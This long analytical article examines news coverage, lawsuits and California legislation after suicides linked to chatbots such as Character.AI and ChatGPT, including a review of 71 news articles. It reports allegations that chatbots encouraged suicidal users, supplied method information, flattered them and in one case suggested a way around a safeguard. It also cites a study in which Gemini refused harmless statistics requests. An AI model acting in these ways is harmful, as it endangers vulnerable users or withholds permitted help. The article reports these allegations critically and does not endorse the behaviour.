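Reporters covering deaths linked to chatbots have had even less research to draw on than those covering social media, but often a better record of what happened. Chatbot apps usually save conversations, so relatives can read what the person typed and what the software replied. These logs were central to the first reports on the Belgian man in 2023, on Sewell Setzer in 2024 and on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025.

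### How the stories reached the press

The Belgian newspaper La Libre called the man Pierre and his widow Claire. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) drew on a two-hour interview with Claire and her parents, and on Pierre's conversations with the chatbot, which the newspaper had read. The article mentions no lawyer or lawsuit. Claire's father had heard Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert, call on television for "more accountability and transparency from the tech giants". He wrote to her about his son-in-law, and she put the family in touch with the newspaper.

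De Ketelaere therefore had a view about who was responsible before she heard of Pierre. She set it out in a companion interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, comparing chatbots with new medicines, whose makers have to test them for side effects. She also suspected that people in an online community had been amusing themselves at Pierre's expense by feeding human dialogue into the chatbot, but this is better treated as a guess, since her evidence was mostly what she had read in the developers' online discussions.

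In the Setzer case, lawyers helped bring the story to the press. Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote the first report, which the academic website ISPR abridged as *Can AI, and our robot stories, be blamed for a teen’s suicide?* (2024). He met Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, during what he called "a news media tour timed with the filing of her lawsuit". Garcia, herself a lawyer, brought printed chat logs. The firm representing her had already sued Meta and TikTok. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, used to sue asbestos companies and turned to technology companies after Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's documents.

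Roose reported the lawyers' account but also told readers that "a bit of a doom-industrial complex" was forming around harms to children, and that some critics saw a moral panic or a way for lawyers to make money.

Kashmir Hill of The New York Times was the first to report on Adam Raine's death, as 404 Media noted. Her article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, appeared as his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. A friend had introduced them to Meetali Jain, whose organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, had also worked on Garcia's case. The parents declined to give the newspaper the full transcript, so Hill relied on the examples in the complaint, which in effect let the family's lawyers choose which of Adam's conversations the public read first. By December the family had given portions of the transcripts to Tuquero (2025),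 a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

The New York Times was also suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, and Hill's article disclosed this. The lawsuit gives readers some reason to be wary of the newspaper's choice of subject, but less reason to doubt the article itself, which included OpenAI's reply and several facts that did not help the parents' case.

Excerpts from a chat log can mislead even if each one is accurate. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the log of another user who died, Sophie Rottenberg. She had mostly used the chatbot to find recipes, edit job applications and think of names for a puppy. She had also told it to act as her therapist, using a prompt someone had shared on Reddit. Lawyers have no reason to include the recipes in a complaint, but without them a reader may think she talked to the chatbot about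 little except death.

### Who acts in the headlines

La Libre took its headline from Claire's statement that without the conversations "my husband would still be here", which doesn't describe anyone as acting. Belga News Agency made the man the grammatical subject, as did The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023).

The Brussels Times also named the wrong product in its headline, although its first sentence said that the man had talked to a chatbot called Eliza. Belga reported that an American start-up had built Eliza with GPT-J, an open-source alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. La Libre had made a similar mistake by referring to "ChatGPT technology". ChatGPT was four months old and famous, which probably explains both errors. Anyone who read only the Brussels Times headline would have connected OpenAI with a death that did not involve its chatbot.

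The coverage of Sewell Setzer's death gave the software a larger role. Roose's headline asked whether "A.I." could be blamed. The headline of the Associated Press report, which ABC News ran as *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, blamed the chatbot and said only at the end that this was a lawsuit's allegation. A year later, the headline of Barron (2025), *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, asked whether the chatbot could "Be Held Responsible". Taken literally, the answer is no, because nobody can sue a chatbot, and Garcia was suing the company that made it.

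In the Raine case, Hill's headline called ChatGPT a friend a suicidal teenager had confided in, which describes a relationship without attributing the death to either party. Other headlines used the plaintiffs' language. The complaint called ChatGPT a "suicide coach", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), and the lawyers' press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) said it had "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam. The Associated Press used "coached" in the headline of O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, and 404 Media used "encouraged" in its own. Both attributed the claim to the parents or their lawsuit.

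One headline also covered the company's conduct. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) went on to say that the lawyers would prove OpenAI had "rushed its chatbot to market to pocket billions". The first half of the headline attributes the death to what the chatbot wrote, and the second half gives a reason why someone could have prevented it. The claim about OpenAI is also an allegation, which the lawyers had not yet had to prove.

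### Other causes in the first reports

All three of the longer first reports mentioned other possible causes.

| Death | Other possible causes in the first report | Who blamed the chatbot or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian man | Two years of growing anxiety about the climate, a stalled doctorate, isolation, intense religious belief, and an emergency psychiatrist who had offered no treatment a year earlier | His widow, and a psychiatrist he saw from time to time |
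| Sewell Setzer | Trouble at school, withdrawal from friends and hobbies, recent diagnoses of anxiety and a mood disorder, and mild Asperger's syndrome | His mother |
| Adam Raine | Removal from his school basketball team, a long-term illness, the isolation of online schooling, medication and dark reading | His parents |

Some of these facts could be either rival explanations or effects of the chatbot. Sewell's parents saw him withdraw and his grades fall during the months in which he was talking to Character.AI. He may have turned to the chatbot because he was unhappy, or the chatbot may have made him unhappy. Pierre's case is somewhat clearer. His anxiety began about two years before his death and he talked to Eliza only in the last six weeks, so Eliza cannot have started his decline, though it may have made it much worse.

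Roose wrote that adolescent mental health problems "rarely stem from a single cause". Hill wrote that nobody could know with certainty why Adam took his life, and quoted the suicide prevention expert Jonathan Singer as saying "it's rarely one thing". Readers who finished either article had good reason to doubt that a chatbot was the whole explanation.

Shorter reports gave less background. The Associated Press did not mention Sewell's diagnoses or his sessions with a therapist, though it discussed poor mental health among young Americans generally. Roose included a conversation in which the chatbot urged Sewell not to hurt himself, but the Associated Press quoted only their final exchange. Hill's article was long but did not mention that, according to 404 Media's report on the complaint, Adam had told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died.

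In each case, the relatives or their lawyers made nearly the same claim, that the person would still be alive without the chatbot. None of them could know this, but it was the most quotable thing they said, and La Libre based its headline on it.

### Seventy-one articles

Hudon's review in JMIR Mental Health is the broadest evidence on how the press covers these cases. The researchers searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT suicide" and "AI chatbot psychosis" and screened the first 100 results of each search. They kept 71 of 214 articles, those in English or French that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. The 71 articles covered 36 cases. ChatGPT was the product in 51 articles and Character.AI in 10. American outlets published 48.

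Two coders recorded what each article said, but many entries are missing. The table's last column shows how far the share of articles with each feature would fall if none of the uncoded articles had it.

| What the article did | Articles coded | Share of coded articles | Lowest possible share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly blamed the AI system's behaviour | 45 of 61 | 74% | 63% |
| Mainly blamed the company or its design choices | 8 of 61 | 13% | 11% |
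| Gave a mixed or unclear cause | 6 of 61 | 10% | 8% |
| Mainly blamed a failure by regulators or platforms | 2 of 61 | 3% | 3% |
| Relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 | 56% | 48% |
| Included a call for regulation | 51 of 60 | 85% | 72% |
| Mentioned a lawsuit | 42 of 45 | 93% | 59% |
| Acknowledged another explanation | 4 of 61 | 7% | 6% |

Most of the findings hold under this test. At least 63 percent of the articles mainly blamed the system's behaviour, and at least 72 percent included a call for regulation. The figure for lawsuits is much less certain. Coders left that entry blank for 26 articles, perhaps because many mentioned no legal action, so the true share could be anywhere between 59 and 96 percent.

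Hudon gives the last row as 4 of 71 articles, but coders recorded a "no" for only 57, leaving 10 without an entry. The finding is striking either way, though reporters often mentioned stress in the person's life without presenting it as an alternative explanation, and 12 articles explicitly reported a history of mental illness.

Hudon predicted that many articles would use causal language stronger than their evidence justified, but reporters were more careful. Of 61 articles, 33 used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and only 5 used "caused". Lawsuits may have encouraged this caution. Six of the seven articles that relied mainly on a legal complaint used "alleged", compared with two of the eight that relied mainly on relatives' testimony. These numbers are tiny, but the explanation is plausible, because a reporter summarising a complaint has a more obvious legal reason to write "alleged"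 than one quoting a grieving parent.

Only one of the 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical records. This is a serious gap because chat logs can show what someone told a chatbot, but not what a doctor had found or what happened at home that evening. Companies supplied little of the missing information. Of the 60 articles coded for the company's response, 27 reported new safety measures, 17 reported that the company declined to comment, and just 4 reported that it denied or disputed the claims.

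### How far to trust the counts

The articles date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026, although the researchers searched from November 2022 onwards. The sample therefore omits all three first reports. It begins three weeks after the Raines sued, on the day that Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee. Many reporters in the sample wrote after lawyers and campaigners had told the public whom they blamed. The review can't show how people first came to explain the deaths that way, and it may understate how often early reports mentioned other causes.

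The 71 articles also cover only 36 cases, so their judgements are not all independent. If ten reporters summarise the same complaint, each will probably repeat its account of what the chatbot did, adding ten to the count for "AI system behaviour". Counting each case once might give quite different shares.

The two coders examined every article separately and settled their differences by discussion, but Hudon does not report how often they agreed beforehand. Researchers usually calculate this with a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. The omission matters most for the distinction between the system's behaviour and the company's design choices, because a coder could reasonably put "OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him" in either category. In the published article, Hudon explains how the coders classified words such as "alleged" and "caused", but not how they separated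 these two categories. The combined count of 53 articles that blamed the product is therefore more reliable than the separate count for either category.

None of the categories in the results covers blame on the user, the family or an illness. Perhaps no article mainly blamed any of them, or coders had to put such articles under "mixed or unclear". At most six articles could have been coded that way, so the main finding would not change, but the review is poor evidence that reporters have stopped blaming parents altogether.

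The sample cannot show how dangerous chatbots are, because the researchers searched for crises and could not compare them with the number of people who use chatbots without one. In the coded articles, 19 of 21 reports about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The difference probably reflects what editors consider news, or which families sue, since reporters and lawyers seldom take up the case of a teenager who recovers in hospital. The results cover age and gender but not race or class, so they are of little use for testing whether the victims' social standing explains the coverage.

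### "Admits" and "encourages"

Many critics would say the 45 articles that blamed the system's behaviour were mistaken, because a company decides how that system behaves. In *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an essay in The Present Age, the media critic Parker Molloy objected to a Wall Street Journal notification that ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions". The man, Jacob Irwin, had gone to hospital several times with manic episodes. His mother then prompted ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong, and it generated text that read like a confession.

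Molloy thought the article contained a better story than the one in the notification. A former OpenAI employee, Miles Brundage, had told the newspaper that companies knew flattering chatbots were risky but were trading this off "against shipping new models". Brundage knew how OpenAI made decisions and could be asked to defend his claim. ChatGPT had no memory of weighing safety against speed, so its "confession" was not evidence of why the company acted as it did.

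Several outlets made a similar mistake in early 2026, when they reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had admitted to lapses that let people create deepfake images and was fixing them. Tech Policy Press explained that Grok had produced the apology because a user asked for a "heartfelt" one, and that the text contained no real information about what had happened. The reports led readers to believe the problem was being dealt with, although nobody at xAI had said so. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) found that Grok was still producing the images five days later.

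Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, extended the criticism to a headline that said ChatGPT had "encouraged" a suicidal man to isolate himself. They work for EPIC, the digital rights group, and want journalists to describe chatbots as products, partly because EPIC is promoting a bill that would make developers liable for harm their products cause. Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, also warned that words such as "lie" and "scheme" imply more agency than a machine may have. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested changing the chatbots' own wording, according to a New York Times article by Hill that FlowingData (2025) excerpted. Instead of apologising when it refuses a request, ChatGPT would state that OpenAI had designed it to refuse.

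However, "admits" implies knowledge in a way that "encourages" does not. A speaker has to know that something is true to admit it, and a chatbot asked about its own failures mostly produces text that resembles an admission. "Encourages" can describe the effect of words on a reader, whatever produced them. A recorded message, for example, could encourage somebody to jump a queue even though a recording has no intentions. One reader made roughly this point in a comment on another Techdirt article, adding that the manufacturer is liable when a tool malfunctions.

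The plaintiffs also need the chatbot's words as evidence of a design fault. In their complaint, the Raines call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". A reporter could hardly explain this claim without saying what ChatGPT had written. The Irish Times' *A teenager started by asking AI for help with his homework* (2025) described the affirming messages in the legal papers as the model "responding as it was designed to", which kept the chatbot as the grammatical subject but still directed attention to the people who designed it.

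Hill's article goes further by reporting how OpenAI decided what its chatbot should do when users bring up suicide. A member of the company's safety team told her that an earlier version gave users a crisis hotline and stopped discussing suicide. Experts advised OpenAI that continued conversation might help more, and users found the abrupt ending jarring, so the company chose to have the chatbot offer resources and keep talking. Whether readers think that choice was humane or reckless, they can see that people made it, and it gives them a better basis for judging the company than the tone of the chatbot's replies.

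There is a case for plain verbs even when they are inaccurate. The programmer Simon Willison accepted in 2023 that chatbots have no intentions, but he argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that a clear warning was worth the error. This is a good argument for telling parents what a chatbot might say to a child. It is a much weaker defence of "ChatGPT admits", which warns nobody and invites readers to trust the chatbot's account of itself.

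Hudon's figures only partly support the critics. Describing a chatbot as an agent may obscure the company that made it, but most of the articles still included a call for regulation, which would have to bind companies.

### Why guidelines warn against single causes

The World Health Organization and American suicide prevention groups publish guidance for journalists on reporting suicide. They advise reporters to leave out the method, avoid sensational headlines, include sources of help and not attribute a death to a single cause.

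The simplest reason for the last rule is accuracy. Most suicides follow a combination of circumstances, such as mental illness, a loss, isolation and a crisis when the person is least able to cope. A reporter who learns about one of these in the first week may never hear about the others, particularly if medical records are private.

The rule also protects readers. If an article says that a boy died because a chatbot encouraged him, another unhappy boy who uses the same chatbot may recognize his own situation and conclude that it leads to suicide. An article that mentions treatment and other influences gives him more reason to think that something could change. Researchers take this risk seriously because suicides tend to rise after heavy coverage of a famous person's suicide. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the best available studies and found an average increase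 of about 13 percent. They found no clear increase after reports of suicide in general, so the danger from a story about an unknown teenager is less certain.

Journalists covering chatbots often don't follow the guidance. Hudon found a helpline or other crisis resource in only 18 of 71 articles. Hudon also classed 29 headlines as alarmist and 8 more as moral panic.

The rule against describing suicide methods is difficult to apply in the Raine case because the most serious accusation is that ChatGPT supplied information about them. A reporter can say that it did, and that the company's safeguards were supposed to prevent it, without repeating what it wrote. That is enough for readers to judge the company. Several of the first reports printed considerably more, which the complaint made easy to do.

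The guidelines still allow reporters to scrutinize companies. A reporter can describe a chatbot as one possible contributor, investigate how its maker tested it, and tell readers that the person had other problems. The guidelines rule out treating a possible contributor as the explanation, which is what headlines most often encourage.

### Is suicide too poorly understood to blame a chatbot?

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* goes further than the guidelines, arguing that anyone who blames a chatbot claims to understand something that experts do not. The psychiatrist Igor Galynker lost three patients to suicide in a career of nearly 40 years, and none had told him that they intended to harm themselves. One review found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any such intention in the preceding week or month. If a doctor in the same room could not foresee a suicide,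 the article argues, a columnist cannot be sure that a chatbot was responsible for one. It suggests that people blame chatbots, as they earlier blamed cyberbullying and then social media, because having a culprit is easier to live with than not knowing the cause.

The argument is strong against the claim that a particular person would certainly have lived without the chatbot. Nobody can tell from chat logs what Adam Raine would have done if he had never opened ChatGPT, and he might have found similar material with a search engine. But a death can have an explanation even if nobody could have predicted it. Doctors are confident that cigarettes cause lung cancer, even though they can't say which smokers will get it, because they can compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has yet done this properly for chatbots and suicide.

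Galynker's experience also applies poorly to these cases. His patients concealed their intentions, whereas Adam had discussed his with ChatGPT for months, according to the complaint. ChatGPT had information that Adam's parents, his friends and perhaps his doctors lacked. Even if psychiatrists cannot forecast suicide in patients who say nothing, it is reasonable to ask what the company had designed ChatGPT to do with that information.

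More people talk to chatbots about suicide than the news coverage might suggest. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The company also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It called these figures preliminary, and they depend on how well software detects distress in what people type. OpenAI did not say how many of those users later harmed themselves.

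These figures support the sceptics in one respect. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users resembled the rest of the world, around 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Some would inevitably have discussed it with the chatbot beforehand. A log full of despair therefore does not prove that the chatbot caused it, and 36 cases in the news are far too few to show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

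The same figures make the companies' choices more important. A design that slightly worsens the outcome for one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people would harm about 1,200 people in a week, and a design that slightly improves it could help as many. Both may be happening. Hill cited a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, some of whom said they no longer had suicidal thoughts. She also cited a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

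Techdirt concedes that a chatbot can make things worse for someone in crisis, for example by validating their hopelessness. A careful critic of the companies would say much the same, so the remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give a contribution that nobody can measure. In the comments, one reader compared the chatbot to a person who encourages a friend to die and asked whether we would hesitate to blame that person. Another, who had lost a friend to suicide at school, replied that blaming others denies the dead their own agency and may tempt a suicidal person who wants someone else to suffer for their death.

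Reporters can avoid part of this dispute by asking how the product behaves, which doesn't require knowing why anyone died. O'Brien and Ortutay set the Raines' accusations beside a study by the research organisation RAND, published the day the parents sued. Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions. ChatGPT consistently answered some others that McBain thought should have been a warning sign, while Gemini refused even harmless requests for statistics. The researchers asked only single questions and did not test long conversations, where OpenAI said in response to the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable.

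## Chatbot suicides: lawsuits and new laws

As in the Los Angeles social media case, the lawyers for Megan Garcia and for Adam Raine's parents focused on how the companies had built their products, and did not have to prove that the products were the only thing that had gone wrong in the boys' lives.

### Garcia: is a chatbot a product?

In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Orlando. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had recently rehired them and licensed the company's technology. She mainly claimed that the app's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn families about the danger. She alleged, for example, that characters presented themselves as real people, and that children could have sexual conversations with them because the company made no serious attempt to check ages. She also accused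 the company of negligence and deceptive trade practices.

Character Technologies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, relying on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. It argued that a chatbot's replies were speech, like a character's lines in a video game, and that its users had a right to receive them. It also denied that the app was a product, since courts have generally refused to apply product liability to ideas and words.

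In May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for those about the ideas expressed in it. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

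Her distinction resembles the one between design and content in the social media cases, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose design produces the content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning is convincing for a missing age check but less so for a chatbot's affectionate tone, which is both a design choice and a form of expression.

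The ruling was only a first step, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. No jury heard the evidence, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. No appeals court reviewed it, because Character.AI settled with several families in January 2026. One was the family of Juliana Montoya, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

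### Raine: OpenAI says the product was misused

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in August 2025. They too claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

In October the family amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They alleged that the company had at first instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and later to stay in the conversation. This is apparently the change that a member of OpenAI's safety team had described to The New York Times as a response to expert advice. A jury might therefore have to decide whether OpenAI kept suicidal users talking to help them or to hold their attention.

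In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. It noted that its terms forbid anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, forbid using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and warn users not to rely on what it tells them. According to OpenAI, Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, which had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

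The misuse argument puts the blame back on the user. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting a boy for using ChatGPT just as the company had programmed it to work. The family also alleged that ChatGPT had suggested a way around one of its safeguards.

Edelson has the stronger argument. In product liability cases, misuse generally defeats a claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI knew that suicidal people talked to ChatGPT, because it had written rules for those conversations and later estimated how many users had them each week. It also knew that teenagers used the product. A sentence in the terms of service is weak evidence that the company could not have foreseen a teenager using it without permission.

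OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger, and it doesn't depend on blaming Adam. If he had been suicidal for years, the family will have to show that ChatGPT made a real difference. Repeated advice to seek help is also relevant, but a jury could decide it meant little if the same conversations contained dangerous information. The case was still pending in September 2026, when NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots.

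State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, Florida's in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

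A state that accuses OpenAI of deception avoids some of the difficulties in the Raine case. It can prove its claim by comparing what the company told the public with what its staff knew, without showing exactly why one person died. Misuse is also a poor defence, because a customer's breach of the terms of service does not affect whether the company's advertising was true.

### How news reports reached California's first chatbot law

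Legislators acted before these cases finished. In California, it is unusually easy to trace a law back to news reports, because committee staff write an analysis of each bill and cite their sources.

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in early 2025. To show that the danger was "not just hypothetical", the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, quoted stories from The New York Times, the Associated Press, NPR and The Washington Post, all about families suing Character.AI. It reprinted a long extract from the New York Times report on Sewell Setzer, including his messages to the chatbot, but left out the report's mentions of his diagnoses and trouble at school. Senators who read only the analysis would therefore have missed these other possible causes of his death.

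The staff wrote only that people were blaming the chatbot for Sewell's death. Padilla went further in a statement in the analysis, saying the death had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children".

Garcia testified at several hearings, according to Padilla's office. A photograph in StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* shows her with Padilla at a press conference on 8 July, the day an Assembly committee considered the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) also mentioned the Belgian man's death, citing The Brussels Times.

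By then the main dispute was over which chatbots the bill should cover. The trade group TechNet and its allies argued that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT posed less risk than chatbots built to play characters. The committee's staff disagreed, citing a New York Times profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

The day after The New York Times reported Adam Raine's death, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) sent his colleagues a letter retelling the story and arguing that SB 243 had to keep applying to "general-purpose models like ChatGPT". The law's final definition exempts only certain narrow uses, such as bots that do nothing except customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT therefore still appears to be covered, and the news of Adam's death probably helped to keep it covered.

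The duties became weaker. The table compares the April bill with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October.

| Subject | Bill in April 2025 | Law in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use | Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent them | No duty |
| Telling users that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | Known minors, with a reminder every three hours; other users only if they could mistake it for a person |
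| Suicidal users | A protocol that includes referral to a crisis service | A protocol for preventing suicide content, including referral to a crisis service |
| Yearly report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to a crisis service, and what its protocols are |
| Outside audits | Regular | None |
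| Lawsuits by people the violation injured | Allowed | Allowed |

The final version also told companies to take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions when they know a user is a minor.

Padilla's August letter still listed a ban on "addictive engagement patterns", so legislators must have dropped the ban within weeks of the first reports about Adam, despite sympathetic coverage. Trade groups had objected to the audits and to reminders from general-purpose chatbots, and legislators at least partly met both objections in the final text. They kept the required referral to a crisis service, which companies could easily accept because, as the committee's staff had noted, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already made such referrals.

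After the signing, Garcia said that a chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide or help anyone plan one. The law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing this, but it can't guarantee that the protocol works.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept a companion chatbot from children if it was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This behaviour included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, having sexually explicit conversations, and putting flattery ahead of facts or safety.

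AB 1064 would have regulated the product itself, by requiring a company to show that its chatbot could not foreseeably behave badly with a child. SB 243 lets a company sell a chatbot that sometimes does so, provided the company maintains a protocol. Supporters of AB 1064 used the allegations in Garcia and Raine to argue for the bill, and called the deaths "the direct result of design choices".

The industry's coalition replied that no general-purpose system could meet the test. It argued that advice about healthy eating might encourage a user with an eating disorder the system didn't know about, so companies would have to exclude everyone under 18. Newsom made nearly the same argument in his veto message, writing that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan blamed lobbying for the veto, according to her office's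 *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The similarity between the two arguments makes this plausible, but the objection was also serious, because "foreseeably capable" is a very demanding standard for software that can produce almost any sentence.

### Adam's Law

Newsom had promised to work on another bill, which became SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, as the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows.

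Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to companies that let children use their chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and reduce them. It must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output, including encouragement of self-harm, romantic interest in a child, claims to be conscious, and excessive flattery. Several items on this list come from AB 1064, but the test is now whether the company took reasonable measures, rather than what the chatbot could foreseeably do.

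Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off by default, and children get at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so a child whose account isn't linked to a parent's keeps the defaults. The rules on memory are somewhat looser for users aged 16 and 17.

The table compares what the main laws and bills would require companies to do. It includes New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, and the GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in October 2025.

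| Law or bill | Product design | Warnings and crisis referral | Age limits | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | None | Reminders that the chatbot is not human; crisis referral | None | None |
| SB 243 | Measures against sexual material for known minors | Reminders for known minors; a notice that chatbots may not suit some minors; crisis referral | None | None |
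| AB 1064 (vetoed) | No chatbot for children if it could foreseeably do listed harms | None | Under-18s lose access to any chatbot that fails the test | None |
| Adam's Law | Risk assessments, audits and measures against 14 kinds of output | Regular notices that the chatbot is AI; crisis referral | No minimum age, but default time limits | Parents control the defaults and can block children under 16 |
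| GUARD Act (bill) | Penalties for chatbots that encourage minors towards suicide or sexual conduct | Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | No AI companions for under-18s | None |

Another federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design. That would settle a question Conway answered only provisionally. Neither bill had become law by September 2026, when NPR reported that no federal law governed AI systems or their developers.

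News reports have made California's laws sound stricter than they are. Lecher (2026) wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the legal text, companies that find a credible and imminent threat can choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and connecting the child directly to a crisis helpline. They must notify a parent, where practicable, only once they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

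In those cases, and whenever it has alerted a parent to a threat, the company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The Setzer and Raine lawsuits depended heavily on logs that the families happened to find, and future plaintiffs will have a better chance of getting such records.

Children or their parents can sue over actual harm if a company breaks the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful output. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The total would be small for OpenAI if few children were affected, but large if thousands were.

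The law also appears to leave a gap in SB 243's special duties towards known minors. It sets no later date for deleting those duties, so they should lapse on 1 January 2027, when new California laws normally take effect, but most of the replacements start six months later. The general duty to maintain a suicide protocol continues throughout.

Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher on companies. They included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, and they allowed families to seek punitive damages, according to successive summaries published by CalMatters. The final text has neither provision. Dropping the general duty is a significant loss because chatbots change every few months, and the duty would have covered dangers that nobody had thought to list.

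Legislators did not blame only the product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) referred to a "societal loneliness epidemic" in explaining why people use these systems, but the law does nothing about loneliness.

### Companies at the drafting table

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, although its lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In between, OpenAI proposed a ballot measure. Padilla's office complained that the measure copied the language of SB 243 to "freeze" stronger regulation. In January 2026 OpenAI merged its measure with a rival one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. LAist reported that other advocates objected to Common Sense negotiating alone with the company.

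OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its mind about Adam's Law, as the final version was easier to accept than the drafts. Altman reportedly approached Newsom shortly before it passed. Gizmodo wrote that it was unclear whether this affected the text, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week. In a letter to Newsom, O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, praised the law for preserving teenagers' access to ChatGPT and expected "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the state implemented it.

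In September 2026 NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. NPR found that many state bills had heavy input from the technology industry, and that some laws already in force exempted most popular chatbots. Bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243, which consumer advocates already considered friendly to industry.

These exemptions could cover the products involved in several of the deaths. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are both general-purpose chatbots. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who had died by suicide, sued Google over his relationship with Gemini. Google responded that "AI models are not perfect" and said Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline.

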